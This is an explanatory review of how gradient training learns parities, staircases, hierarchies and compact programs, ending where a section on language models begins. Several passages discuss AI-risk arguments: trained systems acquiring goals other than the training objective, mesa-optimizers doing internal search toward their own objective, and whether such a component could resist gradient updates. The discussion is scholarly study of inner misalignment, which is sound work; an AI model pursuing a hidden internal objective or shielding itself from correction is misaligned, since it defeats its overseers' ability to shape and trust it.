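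Barak and colleagues explain the success by a small difference between the slopes for relevant and irrelevant inputs. Consider a single ReLU with 51 inputs and all its weights set to 1, when the label is the product of four of the inputs. The unit is active whenever most inputs are positive. If the loss is minus the label times the output, the slope for a weight depends on how strongly whether the unit is active correlates with the label times that input. The label times a relevant input reduces to the product of the other three relevant inputs, while the label times an irrelevant input is a product of five inputs.

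Whether most inputs are positive correlates slightly with any product of three inputs and less with any product of five. As a result, the slopes are about 0.00115 for relevant inputs and 0.00007 for irrelevant ones, a ratio of 16, even though the starting weights favoured no input. Averaging over millions of examples would identify all four relevant inputs in a single step. With smaller batches, noise hides the difference at any one step, but over many steps the noise partly cancels while the relevant weights keep growing.

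A simplified network shows why this growth is invisible at first. It takes three blocks of 100 inputs, each with one relevant input, and multiplies together the weighted sums of the three blocks. All weights start at 1. With the same loss and very small steps, the irrelevant weights don't change on average, while each relevant weight w grows at the rate w², because its slope is the product of the other two relevant weights.

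| Share of training time | Relevant weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 50.0% |
| 50% | 2 | 50.2% |
| 80% | 5 | 53% |
| 90% | 10 | 66% |
| 95% | 20 | 94% |
| 99% | 100 | 100% |

Halfway through, the relevant weights have doubled, but the combined effect of the 99 other inputs in each block is still larger. Barak and colleagues proved that in such networks the share of time spent near 50% accuracy approaches 100% as the blocks get larger. In ordinary networks, they found that the largest change in any weight since the start of training grew steadily during the plateau. A blind search keeps nothing from its failed attempts, so after 10,000 of them it would be no closer to success than at the start.

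Steady progress can still be very slow. Each additional relevant bit shrinks the initial difference between the slopes by a factor of about √n, so detecting it takes about n times as many examples. The total computation therefore grows as n^O(k), or n to a power proportional to k. This is close to the lower limit for learning parities by statistical queries, so a better architecture can't avoid most of the computation if the gradients are noisy. For larger n, the measured training times grew even faster than the pattern from small n suggested.

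The proofs also cover less than the experiments. For ordinary two-layer networks, Barak and colleagues proved success only with batches of about n^k examples and special starting weights. They proved success with small batches only for the simplified networks.

### Seeing the same example twice

The leap conjecture applies to one-pass training, in which every example is new. Two groups showed in 2024 that using examples more than once can make some functions much easier to learn. Suppose the d inputs are normally distributed numbers and the label y is z³ − 3z, where z is an unknown weighted sum of the inputs with variance 1. Although y depends only on z, the average of yz is 3 − 3 = 0. The slope at the start of training therefore contains very little information about z, and one-pass SGD takes about d² steps to find z.

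The cube of the label is more informative, since the average of y³z is 324. But with squared error, the gradient for a new example contains y only to the first power. When the same example is used again, the first step has already added a multiple of y times the input vector to the weights. The unit's total input now includes y multiplied by the input vector's squared length, which is about d. If the unit's response is curved in a suitable way, the second gradient contains y², y³ and higher powers.

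*Repetita Iuvant* (Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues, 2024) proved that two steps on each of about d·log²d examples are enough to detect the relevant direction for any polynomial of z. *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (Lee, Oko and colleagues, 2024) proved that a network can then reach a low test error with nearly as few examples. This disproved a conjecture by Abbe and colleagues about how much reusing data can help. Lee and colleagues also trained a network with 1,024 ReLUs on labels of this cubic form. Gradient descent on one fixed set of examples reached a low test error when the size of the set was roughly proportional to d. SGD with new examples failed even to find the direction, although it used far more examples.

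Both proofs use a modified training procedure. Lee and colleagues train one layer at a time, and Arnaboldi and colleagues use each example twice in a row. Arnaboldi and colleagues expect the same effect when a whole pass over the data separates the two uses, as in ordinary training, but they did not prove it.

Reusing examples doesn't help with parities in this way, because when every label y is +1 or −1, y² is always 1 and y³ equals y, so the higher powers add no information. Arnaboldi and colleagues show that the sign of z₁z₂z₃ stays hard to learn with repeated examples, whereas the product itself becomes easy because its size varies. Intermediate steps still help with the sign. When the researchers added z₁² − 1 to it, the network first found z₁ and then used it to find z₂ and z₃, in about d·log d steps in total.

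### Learning a hierarchy one layer at a time

In a staircase, each new term adds a few bits to an earlier one. Deep networks might also learn functions in which each level combines features from the level below, as when edges make up shapes and shapes make up objects. Two proofs from 2026 show that, under strong assumptions, gradient training can learn such functions.

*Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (Daniely, 2026) studies learning from examples that each have many labels. The simplest labels are easy functions of the input, such as whether a region of an image is dark. Every other label is an easy function of simpler ones. SGD trains a residual network, in which each layer adds a correction to the previous layer's output, one layer at a time. The first trained layer learns to predict the simplest labels. Further layers make these predictions more reliable until the next labels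 are easy functions of them, and the process repeats. The training method doesn't require specifying which labels are simple.

For any function that a circuit of moderate size can compute, including very complex ones, Daniely can construct a set of labels from which the network learns it. But every training example must come with all its labels, including the intermediate ones. Daniely acknowledges that a real training image usually has only one, for instance "dog" but not "animal".

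*Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) removed this requirement. In its data, the label is a symbol that expands into s new symbols according to one of m rules. Each new symbol expands in the same way, and the result after L rounds is the input. The learner sees only the input and the label.

The lowest layer learns to predict the label from a single group of s neighbouring symbols. Its predictions are poor, but groups that come from the same parent symbol give the same odds for each label, so the layer produces similar outputs for them. These outputs can stand in for the missing parent symbols, which leaves the next layer with the same task and one level fewer. Ignoring smaller factors, this takes about m^L examples. Earlier experiments and rough calculations suggest that a shallow network needs about m^(s^L).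 With m = 10, s = 2 and L = 3, that is 1,000 examples compared with 100 million.

The proof of Ren and colleagues relies on several assumptions:

- Gradient descent trains one layer at a time, from the input upwards, and each layer predicts the label directly.
- The network's layout matches the data, so the designer must know s.
- No group of symbols can come from two different parents.
- At every level, groups with different parents must give noticeably different odds for the label.

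The last condition ensures a usable signal at each level. The parity of many random bits fails this condition because knowing any small group of the bits still leaves the parity equally likely to be odd or even, so the lowest layer has nothing to learn from.

Training one layer at a time makes each stage a convex problem, which makes the proofs possible. Ordinary training changes all layers together and can behave differently. Barak and colleagues found a parity task that a deep network learned almost perfectly when they trained all its layers together, but training one layer at a time did no better than guessing.

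Working in stages helps even without gradients. *Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods* (Tabanelli, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) replaces gradient descent with a matrix calculation for each layer. Its main example applies a quadratic function to about √d hidden features, each a quadratic function of the d-dimensional input. Recovering the features first should take about d^2.5 examples, compared with d⁴ for a method with fixed features. Simulations agree with the d^2.5 figure, but one step of the theory is still a conjecture.

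### Short programs that SGD fails to find

Many functions without helpful intermediate steps have very short descriptions. Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, tested whether a language model could find such functions by proposing programs. They gave 100 labelled examples to GPT-5 and asked for up to five Python programs that might explain the labels. They ran the programs on another 100 examples and kept the one with the fewest errors. For comparison, they ran a genetic algorithm and trained three language-model architectures, with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, from random weights on the same task.

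There were 13 yes-or-no tasks, each with classes of equal size. The table shows accuracy for seven of them on new inputs of length 100. The second column gives the best of the three networks.

| Task | Networks trained from scratch | Genetic algorithm | Programs proposed by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of all 100 bits | 52.2% | 49.8% | 100% |
| Parity of three unknown bits | 54.3% | 47.0% | 100% |
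| Is the input a palindrome? | 51.6% | 87.1% | 100% |
| Is the number prime? | 58.8% | 51.7% | 100% |
| Is the number plus 47 prime? | 56.0% | 53.5% | 80.6% |
| Counting cycles in a graph | 54.7% | 49.3% | 96.9% |
| Parity computed from a SHA-256 code | 51.0% | 49.0% | 50.1% |

The proposed programs were perfect on ten of the 13 tasks, while the networks trained from scratch scored between 48.6% and 58.8% on all of them. When Singhal and colleagues trained a smaller network on more data, 100,000 examples per task, it fitted those examples perfectly but still scored near 50% on new examples of a ten-bit parity.

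SGD can still learn some of these functions. The networks of Barak and colleagues learned three-bit parities among 50 inputs, though they received new examples at every step rather than 200 in total. Singhal and colleagues prove a lower limit on the number of examples needed by a simplified SGD that changes one parameter at a time and rounds each example's slope to b bits. For a ten-bit parity among 100 inputs, the limit is about 4 million divided by 2^b, ignoring constants. At 22 bits of precision it falls to about one example, so it barely constrains training with ordinary precision.

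Whether the proposals succeed also depends on earlier gradient training. GPT-5 had learned from large amounts of text and code, and for prime numbers it proposed the Miller–Rabin test, a standard published algorithm. Five guesses can succeed only if the model already assigns the right program a high probability. All the methods stayed close to 50% on the SHA-256 task, which uses a function designed to hide any relation between input and output.

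### Writing the steps down

Parities become much easier to learn if the training examples include intermediate results. *Chain Of Thought Compression* (2026) describes the usual scheme. To find the product of eight relevant bits, the model first outputs four products of two bits each, then combines these into two, and finally into one. Training compares each of the seven results with its correct value, so the model only has to learn to multiply two values at a time.

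The leap formula suggests how large the benefit can be. An eight-bit product among 1,000 inputs takes about 10²¹ training steps to learn, but a two-bit product takes about 1,000. The formula wasn't derived for transformers, so these estimates are only a rough guide. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) reports that Kim and Suzuki proved in 2024 that transformers can learn such parities efficiently from written steps. The proofs that parities are hard for gradient methods don't apply here, because they assume the learner is given only the final answer.

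*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a similar advantage for the parity of all the input bits. In *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), small transformers trained with written steps computed parities perfectly at every length from 8 to 256. When the experimenters erased the steps, accuracy fell to about 50%, so these models still needed to write them. Other models, trained with intermediate targets, learned to answer without writing any steps in 15 of 18 runs. Intermediate results can therefore help training even if the finished model never writes them.

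A model can also learn a function with written steps and then compute it without them. *Learning through Internalization* proves this for a simplified one-layer transformer, removing the steps from the training examples one by one until only the answer is left. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives a similar proof for a multi-layer transformer and trains one in four stages of 500 training steps each. Such networks can therefore represent the parity without written steps, and the difficulty is finding the right weights from final answers alone.

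### Whether natural data contain such steps

Researchers designed the staircases, symbol hierarchies and written solutions in these studies to contain useful steps, but it is less clear how often natural data contain them. Daniely argues that people supply many such steps unintentionally, because they label wheels and windows as well as cars, and because the internet contains descriptions at every level of detail. He models a person as a layered circuit that provides extra labels, each a majority vote among randomly chosen parts of one layer. He proves that with enough of these labels, the whole set almost always forms a hierarchy that his network can learn. This plausibly explains why broad training data help, but Daniely doesn't measure how many such steps any real data set contains.

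The order in which networks learn is indirect evidence, but not proof, that simple patterns make complex ones learnable. Abbe and colleagues compare their staircases with the finding that networks first learn roughly what a linear classifier can. But the linear network that learned about the canary and the salmon learned their shared pattern first, and it would have learned the difference between them just as well without that pattern. A stronger test would remove the simple patterns from natural data and check whether networks still learn the complex ones.

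Simple features can also keep a network from learning complex ones. In experiments by Shah and colleagues, networks learned an easy feature that identified the class perfectly and then ignored the complex features. A staircase avoids this because its first term explains only part of the label, which leaves an error that only the later terms can remove. An easy feature in natural data is therefore most useful when it is related to the right answer but not enough to predict it.

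Barak and colleagues leave open whether tasks such as language and programming contain parity-like problems that offer no partial credit. If they do, a network could make hidden progress on such a problem for a long time while its overall loss fell smoothly because it was learning other things.

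## The argument that gradient descent is opportunistic, and its critics, 2019 to 2026

In a staircase function, each part of the solution lowers the loss before the next part exists. Several AI researchers think that gradient descent relies on something similar in every task it learns, because it is opportunistic. They draw conclusions from this about how training differs from natural selection and what might develop inside advanced AI systems. Put together from their writings, the argument runs:

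1. Every parameter has its own slope, and training adjusts all parameters at every step. The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2023) stresses that no part of a network that affects the loss can shield itself from these updates.
2. If a small change to a parameter would lower the loss, gradient descent makes it at once. Millidge adds that it cannot accept a higher loss now in exchange for a lower one later.
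3. A useful change doesn't have to wait for a whole organism to succeed. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, and Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, both contrast training with natural selection in this respect.
4. Training therefore builds on whatever is already partly useful, starting with what is easiest to learn. The writer Gwern Branwen, in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), sums this up as "neural nets are lazy".

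### What the update rule guarantees

The first two premises follow from the update rule, but they don't guarantee that gradient descent will find every change that helps. Each slope measures the effect of changing one parameter alone, so gradient descent misses changes that help only in combination, such as a step off the saddle point of the two-weight network.

Millidge also calls gradient descent stateless, meaning that it keeps no record of earlier steps. This is true of plain SGD. Momentum and Adam keep averages of past gradients, but those averages contain no estimate of where the current step will lead.

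### From easy patterns to general ones

The last premise is about what networks learn, so experiments can test it. Branwen thinks of a large network as many small sub-models. Those that memorize examples or use superficial features learn quickest, and more general ones overtake them only when the data are too varied to memorize. In one of Branwen's examples, addition, a network could probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space it needs for a general method. That is enough for the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, but not for the 10 billion sums of two numbers below 100,000.

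Branwen cites experiments with computer-generated game levels that fit this account. Agents trained on hundreds of levels learned to solve those levels individually and got worse at others, while agents trained on thousands began to succeed on new ones. Shortcut learning also fits this account. But a method that searched globally for the shortest program would also switch from a lookup table to a general rule as the data grew, so a test of opportunism needs a task where a good solution exists but local gradients lead elsewhere.

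Planning can require working backwards, as when tracing a route through a maze from the exit. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) studies a simplified transformer that can represent a circuit for this backward reasoning. Language models usually learn by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word. The paper proves that the gradients from this training move the network away from the circuit. When the network must also predict tokens further ahead, gradient descent reaches the circuit in two phases.

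Training a network to predict the next token and training it to predict further ahead use equally local steps, so the search method can't explain why the results differ. Predicting further ahead changes the loss so that it rewards a part of the circuit that next-token prediction does not. The proof covers a network with some parts fixed in advance, but it shows that opportunism can determine whether a network learns to plan.

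### One score per lifetime

Much of the interest in the third premise comes from a dispute about AI risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, often compares training with evolution. As *Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk* (2025) explains it, natural selection favoured reproduction but produced people who value sex for its own sake and use contraception. Training an AI system to be helpful might likewise produce a system that wants something else.

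Critics reply that natural selection has much less control over a brain than gradient descent has over a network. In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, Scott Alexander asked Eliezer Yudkowsky how the two methods differ, and Yudkowsky pointed to the size of the information bottleneck. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of 2 bits each, or at most 750 megabytes, which is far too little to list the brain's connections, which number on the order of 100 trillion. Genes can only specify how a brain grows and learns, whereas gradient descent sets every parameter of a network directly.

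Barnett and colleagues, who run an AI company, compare evolution to training an algorithm that in turn trains a network. They are not surprised that the outer process has little control over what the inner one learns. Ordinary training acts on the network itself, so they expect the resulting behaviour to follow much more predictably from the data.

Pope adds that nearly everything an animal learns is lost to natural selection. If a brain makes two updates per second, it makes about 1.2 billion in 20 years. These are lost when the animal dies, and selection only slightly changes which genes are common. Human culture, by contrast, passes knowledge on. Even if only one part in 10,000 survives from each generation, Pope estimates that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. Pope thinks this explains why human abilities grew so suddenly, but gives no reason to expect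 the same of AI systems, because a network keeps its weights from one training step to the next.

Researchers can build the two-level process that Pope describes and compare it with direct training. Pope cites Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, in which an outer process searches for starting weights from which an inner process learns quickly. The inner process used 10 to 40 times as much computation as the outer one. Researchers later removed almost all of the inner learning and got about the same performance, so the inner learning had contributed little.

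This difference in control is real, but it doesn't make behaviour predictable on its own. Gradient descent controls what a network does on the training examples. In the model a·x₁ + b·x₂, it set both parameters directly, but the prediction for a new input still depended on their initial values. Quintin Pope reviewed 16 papers on inductive bias and concluded that SGD has many such biases, and that others probably come from interactions between the optimizer, the architecture and the data. Predicting what a network will do in unfamiliar situations would require knowing these biases as well as the training data.

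### Why some writers keep the comparison with evolution

Evolution is opportunistic too, because like gradient descent it has no foresight. Every ancestor of a living animal had to survive and reproduce, whatever its descendants later became, and if mutations are small enough, selection follows the gradient on average. The two methods differ in how they assign credit. In natural selection, credit goes to an organism according to its offspring, while gradient descent gives each parameter its own share of the error. In ordinary training, a language model gets an error for every token it predicts.

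In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue, a pessimist named Doomimir accepts that gradient descent and evolution differ but considers the differences irrelevant, because human evolution is the only known case of an outer optimization process producing a general intelligence. A single case can show that this is possible, but it gives little idea of how likely it is under a different method.

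Other writers accept the comparison but match its parts differently. Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* compares training with evolution, and in-context learning with the learning a human does in a lifetime. A trained model learns in context when it picks up a task from examples or instructions in its input, without changing its weights. Like evolution, training is slow, needs enormous amounts of experience and can erase old abilities while adding new ones. In-context learning is quick and needs only a few examples, like human learning. Buckman calls both gradient descent and evolution "locally-greedy optimization".

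In this mapping, what disappears at death corresponds to what a model picks up during one conversation. The mapping fits the genome less well. Buckman points out that large language models already have more parameters than human DNA can account for, so training may store much more in the weights than evolution stores in genes. A small genome favours compact instructions, which matters for the next part of the dispute.

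### Whether training favours internal search

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2019) examined when training would produce a mesa-optimizer, a network that itself searches for outputs or plans that score well on an internal objective. Its main argument relies on a bias towards simple solutions. A complex task may require different responses in many situations, and a program that searches for good responses can be much shorter than a list of them. If training is biased towards compact solutions, it should tend to produce programs that search. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, which presents part of the same work, predicted mesa-optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, and gave theoretical reasons rather than examples.

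*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) objects that short programs can be very slow. Bogosort, which shuffles a list until it is in order, is one of the shortest sorting programs, but it takes 3.6 million shuffles on average for ten items. A network has a fixed amount of computation for each output, so any search uses capacity that could have improved its direct responses. The small genome limits how many instructions evolution can encode, while modern networks have parameters to spare. The post makes an exception for tasks like random mazes, which have few regularities that could replace a search.

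The AI researcher John Wentworth replied that good search methods test few candidates, and that people working on a hard problem spend most of their time on subproblems and analogies. Under the post's narrower definition, a process that compares so few candidates is hardly search, so part of the disagreement is about what "search" means. Experiments can test whether a network represents several possible actions and compares their consequences before it produces an output.

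*Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk* describes another obstacle to learning search, which repeats the same operation on one candidate after another. A gene can build a structure that is reused throughout a lifetime, but a standard transformer runs each layer only once per token. For the transformer to repeat an operation within that pass, gradient descent would have to build a separate copy of it in every layer involved.

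The post's author at first thought an existing experiment had refuted this, because it found transformers carrying out something like gradient descent internally. The author later decided that the experiment didn't refute the general point, since it used simplified one-layer transformers and very particular problems. A commenter on the post suggested that an attention layer is by design close to a single step of gradient descent, so training wouldn't have to discover the operation separately in each layer. Models that write out their reasoning also have a loop available, since they run once for every token they write.

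One critic of the evolution analogy later conceded that simultaneous updates might let training build structures that evolution could not reach. A mutation usually has to be useful by itself to spread, whereas gradient descent changes many weights together. For example, if a structure's effect is the product of three weights and each weight is 0.1, the product is 0.001. Raising one weight to 1 increases the product only to 0.01, perhaps too little to affect selection, but raising all three to 1 increases it to 1. Gradient descent raises them together because each has a small slope in the right direction. If all three start at zero, however, the slopes are zero too, so simultaneous updates can only strengthen a structure that already has some slight effect.

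Researchers have since found a clear example of internal planning. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) examined a network trained on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Some of the network's channels represent planned paths, and other parts extend those paths. The study also found activity resembling an estimate of how good each move is, and concluded that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. The network is recurrent, meaning it applies the same weights repeatedly, so it has the loop that a transformer lacks. Even the critics expected search on tasks like Sokoban.

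*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) shows that extra layers can make up for much of the loop that transformers lack. It gives a construction for depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before trying another. With k layers, the construction can look ahead 1 + 2^(k−3) steps, so ten layers are enough for 129 steps. The paper proves that gradient training can reach this construction when the training data contain suitable written steps.

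Training can therefore produce internal search, but these results don't show how often it does so on ordinary data. They also don't show whether such a search would have a different objective from the one used in training, as Yudkowsky worries it might. Experiments could address both questions, though the second requires situations in which the two objectives would lead to different actions.

### Whether a component could persist against the updates

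Some researchers have asked whether a network component with its own objective could keep training from changing it. Millidge considers this extremely difficult. If a component makes the output worse, gradient descent weakens the component, its inputs, its outputs and the rest of the network's response to it in the same step.

Suppose a component adds an unwanted amount a·b to an otherwise correct output, with a and b both starting at 1. The loss is ½(ab)², and gradient descent moves both weights towards zero. With a learning rate of 0.1, the unwanted amount falls to 0.19 after 20 steps and to about 0.05 after 100. The decline slows because the slopes shrink as the unwanted amount shrinks.

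Millidge thinks that harmful components would survive more easily under a genetic algorithm, which selects only for improvement in the total score, so a harmful part can spread along with useful ones. Gradient descent corrects each part separately, so its opportunism would be an advantage for safety here.

The argument applies only to components that raise the training loss. A component that doesn't affect the loss receives no gradient from it, so only weight decay or noise would change it. Millidge also limits the argument to training in which the network's outputs don't affect its later training data, which excludes reinforcement learning, and accepts that practical training differs from the ideal case. Millidge spent some time trying to build small counterexamples by hand and failed, but this is weak evidence for the argument. A better test would place a known harmless marker component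 in a small network and measure how quickly different training methods remove it.

### How local steps could find compact programs

Researchers who regard deep learning as a form of program search have to explain how gradient descent, which has no foresight, could find compact programs. Levin search needs to try exponentially many candidates, which gradient descent doesn't do.

One of their main examples is addition modulo 113, where sums start again from 0 on reaching 113. In experiments that Power and others began in 2022, a small transformer was trained on such a task with a fraction of the possible pairs, for example 30% of 12,769. It soon memorized the training pairs but failed on the rest. Much later, when the training loss was close to zero, it learned to answer the other pairs correctly within a few thousand steps.

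Nanda and others worked out in 2023 what had changed. The network had placed the numbers on circles, with the number a at the angle 2πka/113 for a few values of k, so that adding numbers meant adding angles. It scored each possible answer c by adding up terms of the form:

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

The cosines all equal 1 for the right answer, but differ and largely cancel for wrong ones. This short method replaced thousands of memorized sums. Weight decay probably drove the change, since it kept pushing the weights toward zero after the errors had almost disappeared. This improvement was also opportunistic, because weight decay acts on every weight at every step.

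The proposed explanation is that simpler programs lie on the path to more complex ones that share parts with them, so gradient descent could extend a working program instead of testing complete programs one by one. Part of this is easy to justify. With squared error, moving every output a tenth of the way straight towards its target lowers the loss by 19%, and moving it the rest of the way keeps lowering the loss. It remains open whether small changes to the weights can move the outputs that way, which depends on the parameter-function map.

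The hypothesis has to be limited to programs whose parts are useful before the whole is complete, as in staircase functions, because SGD fails to find the very short programs that compute parities over many bits. The addition network also learned its long table before its short method, so "simpler" can't just mean shorter. If it means easier for gradient descent to reach, the hypothesis is circular. There is also no agreed way to say where in the space of weights one program ends and another begins, since the network's behaviour changes smoothly between them.

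Particular cases are easier to test. In 2020 Olah and others found that an image network's detector for dog heads takes its input from detectors for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. If the hypothesis is right, most of these simpler detectors should appear earlier in training than the dog-head detector. Researchers can check this in copies of the network saved during training. They could also suppress the simpler detectors during training. If the dog-head detector still formed as quickly, the simpler detectors would not have been necessary intermediate steps.

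## Whether evolved and trained networks are organized differently inside, 2025 to 2026

The dog-head detector is one unit in a large network, and researchers can test its response to only a sample of all possible images. A network that draws a single small picture is much easier to inspect, because researchers can see what every unit does for every input. Such networks let them compare an evolved network with one trained by gradient descent to produce the same output.

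### Breeding pictures without a target

The evolved networks come from Picbreeder, a website that ran from 2008 to about 2016. A small neural network drew each picture by taking every pixel's x and y coordinates and distance from the centre, and returning a colour for that pixel. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents. The site then mutated and recombined the parents' networks to make the next 15. Visitors could publish their results, and others could continue breeding from them.

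The site set no target, so a visitor whose egg mutated into something like a teapot could then breed teapots. Researchers call this kind of search open-ended. The site's evolutionary algorithm, NEAT, started with very small networks and grew them by occasionally adding a unit or a connection.

### One skull, two networks

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, took pictures of a skull, a butterfly and an apple from Picbreeder and trained new networks to reproduce them. For each picture, they rearranged the evolved network into standard layers without changing what it computed. They then trained a network of the same shape from random weights for 100,000 steps. They call the method SGD, but every step used all 65,536 pixels, so it was full-batch gradient descent. The trained skull looks the same as the evolved one.

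They compared the networks by mapping each hidden unit's response at every pixel and by varying single weights to see how the picture changed. In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate units correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. Varying one weight opens the mouth, and varying another makes the skull wink. In the apple network, varying one weight swings the stem from side to side.

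The trained skull network has 12 layers before its output, and none represents the two halves as symmetric. Many of its maps contain fine patterns that look nothing like a skull and cancel out by the end. Changing its weights distorts the picture in ways that have no recognizable meaning.

Kumar and colleagues call the evolved organization a unified factored representation. "Unified" means that the network encodes a regularity once and reuses it, and "factored" means that separate parts of the network encode separate aspects of the picture. They call the trained networks' organization a fractured entangled representation, which encodes the same regularity several times and mixes aspects that should be separate.

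A unified network can draw two eyes at x = 0.5 and x = −0.5 by computing |x| and drawing a dark spot wherever it equals 0.5. A fractured network can draw one spot at 0.5 and another at −0.5. The pictures are identical, but changing one 0.5 to 0.6 moves both eyes in the unified network and only one in the fractured network. If the fractured network's picture is already perfect, all the slopes are zero, so gradient descent won't merge the two spots.

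As an example of entanglement, let E be the pattern of the eyes and M the pattern of the mouth. One unit computes p = E + 3M, another computes q = E − M, and ½p + ½q gives the correct output, E + M. Doubling the weight on p changes the output to 1.5E + 2.5M, which alters both the eyes and the mouth.

In this example, the combination (p + 3q)/4 is exactly E, so the network does represent the eyes separately, but in a combination of units rather than a single one. To look for such combinations in the trained skull network, Kumar and colleagues redrew its maps using principal component analysis, which regroups the units' responses into the combinations that vary most. The new maps were slightly more orderly but still far from the evolved ones. When they varied weights in random combinations, the evolved skull again changed in meaningful ways, while the trained one did not.

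The objection is weakest for symmetry. Any weighted sum of symmetric maps is also symmetric, so recombining the units of a fully symmetric layer could not produce the asymmetric maps of the trained network. But principal components are only one way to recombine the units, and others might separate the eyes from the mouth.

### Five differences at once

The hypothesis of Kumar and colleagues is that conventional gradient training tends to produce fractured entangled representations, possibly in large models too. If so, it counts against the idea that deep learning finds compact programs. But the two skull networks differ in much more than the optimizer:

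| | Evolved skull | Trained skull |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer | Random changes and selection | Steps against the gradient |
| Goal | None fixed in advance | The finished skull from the first step |
| Choice | Made by people | Made by a loss computed from pixels |
| Size | Grew from a small network | Full size from the start |
| Route | Through symmetric patterns and faces | Straight to the skull |

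Kumar and colleagues' controls mostly rule out other explanations. The layered network can represent the evolved solution exactly, so its shape didn't prevent gradient descent from finding it. Networks with only ReLUs were also disorganized, so the evolved networks' unusual mix of unit types didn't cause the disorganization. When they trained the evolved network's original sparse wiring from random weights, all three runs stalled far from reproducing the skull, so this test couldn't show how the wiring affects a successful network.

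They rely on an older experiment to separate the effect of the optimizer from that of the goal. In 2011 Woolley and Stanley ran NEAT with finished Picbreeder pictures as fixed targets, without people choosing which pictures to breed. The resulting networks had many more units and connections than the Picbreeder networks that first produced those pictures. Mutation, selection and gradual growth therefore don't guarantee a compact network. However, a larger network isn't necessarily a fractured one, and removing the people also removed the series of intermediate pictures they had selected.

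Biology gives another reason to doubt that evolution alone produces cleanly separated parts. Emerging Scholars (2025), a blog, points out that many genes influence many of our traits, which sounds more like an entangled representation than a factored one.

Kumar and colleagues mainly emphasize the order in which the evolved network's features developed. Among the skull's ancestors, symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th iterations, long before anything looked like a skull. A face with eyes and a mouth came next, and later changes built on both. They compare this to a student learning arithmetic before calculus, whereas a language model sees both at once and may develop separate, makeshift arithmetic for calculus.

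Growth could also explain the symmetry. Suppose a unit responds with the bell curve e^(−(ax + by)²). If b = 0, its map is the same on the left and right. But if a = 1 and b = 0.5, the response along the line y = 1 is 0.11 at x = 1 and 0.78 at x = −1. NEAT can add a unit by splitting a single connection, so the new unit may receive only x. In a fully connected network with random weights, every unit starts out receiving every input, and gradient descent would have to bring the unwanted weights to exactly zero.

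### Changing one thing at a time

Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, 2026) rebuilt Picbreeder and replaced the people with vision-language models. The models chose among 15 pictures for 20 generations and then published one. Their pictures were generally less varied and refined than those bred by people, and the models often produced dozens of near-copies of the same form.

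One of Earle and colleagues' networks drew a rough skull. When they varied its weights, the picture changed fairly smoothly and usually still looked like a skull, unlike the picture from the trained network. But they found no weight that opened the mouth or closed an eye. This places the network between Kumar and colleagues' two skull networks.

The replication kept mutation, selection and growth, and mainly changed who made the choices. But Earle and colleagues examined only one skull, which was cruder than the original, and they mention both this and the use of NEAT as possible confounds. They also displayed the weights that changed the picture most, whereas Kumar and colleagues chose examples that showed each network at its best. The search wasn't fully open-ended, because the models were instructed to evolve pictures of familiar objects.

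In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the evolved network's sparse wiring, gave its connections new random weights and trained them by gradient descent, using Adam. With suitable settings, many hidden maps became symmetric, although the network never became as orderly as the evolved one. Because the training involved no people, open-ended search or route through simpler pictures, the wiring alone seems to account for part of the difference between evolved and trained networks.

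Do and colleagues also started with a dense trained network, repeatedly removed one unit from any pair with very similar maps, and retrained the rest. This reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its maps more symmetric. To score the results, they changed each remaining weight slightly and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed the same object. Their networks scored above 0, while networks that three standard pruning methods had reduced to the same size scored 0.

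For each picture, scores peaked at a particular number of network layers. They were also higher with Muon than with Adam, so the choice of gradient method matters too. But the score measures how well a picture holds up under small changes, so a weight that hardly affects the picture would score as well as one that controls the opening of a mouth.

The strongest evidence that gradient descent can produce orderly networks comes from *Are UFOs Real?*, by two of the original researchers and their colleagues (Sheppard, Albalak et al., 2026). They trained networks on the butterfly with Adam, using full batches and a fixed target. They added a second network to compress the hidden maps, in one version to two numbers per map. The loss included the compression error, so training favoured maps with regularities that made them easier to compress.

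The resulting networks had more symmetric maps than those trained without the extra term, though not from every random start, and they drew the butterfly's body slightly less accurately. Training with gradients toward a fixed target therefore does not always produce disorder. The ordinary loss rewards only the right colours, but a different loss can also reward order.

A penalty on irregular maps can be expected to produce regular ones, so Sheppard and colleagues also tested whether it helps a small transformer learn division modulo 97, a task much like the addition modulo 113 in earlier experiments. With weight decay alone, the transformer reached 99% accuracy on new examples after a median of 98,000 steps. Adding the fastest version of the penalty reduced the median to 8,000.

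Part of this gain may have a simpler cause, because a second network with fixed random weights, which had learned nothing about regularity, still reduced the median to 33,000 steps. The learned version of the same penalty reduced it to 13,000. These figures count only the transformer's training steps, not the second network's computation.

### From tiny networks to language models

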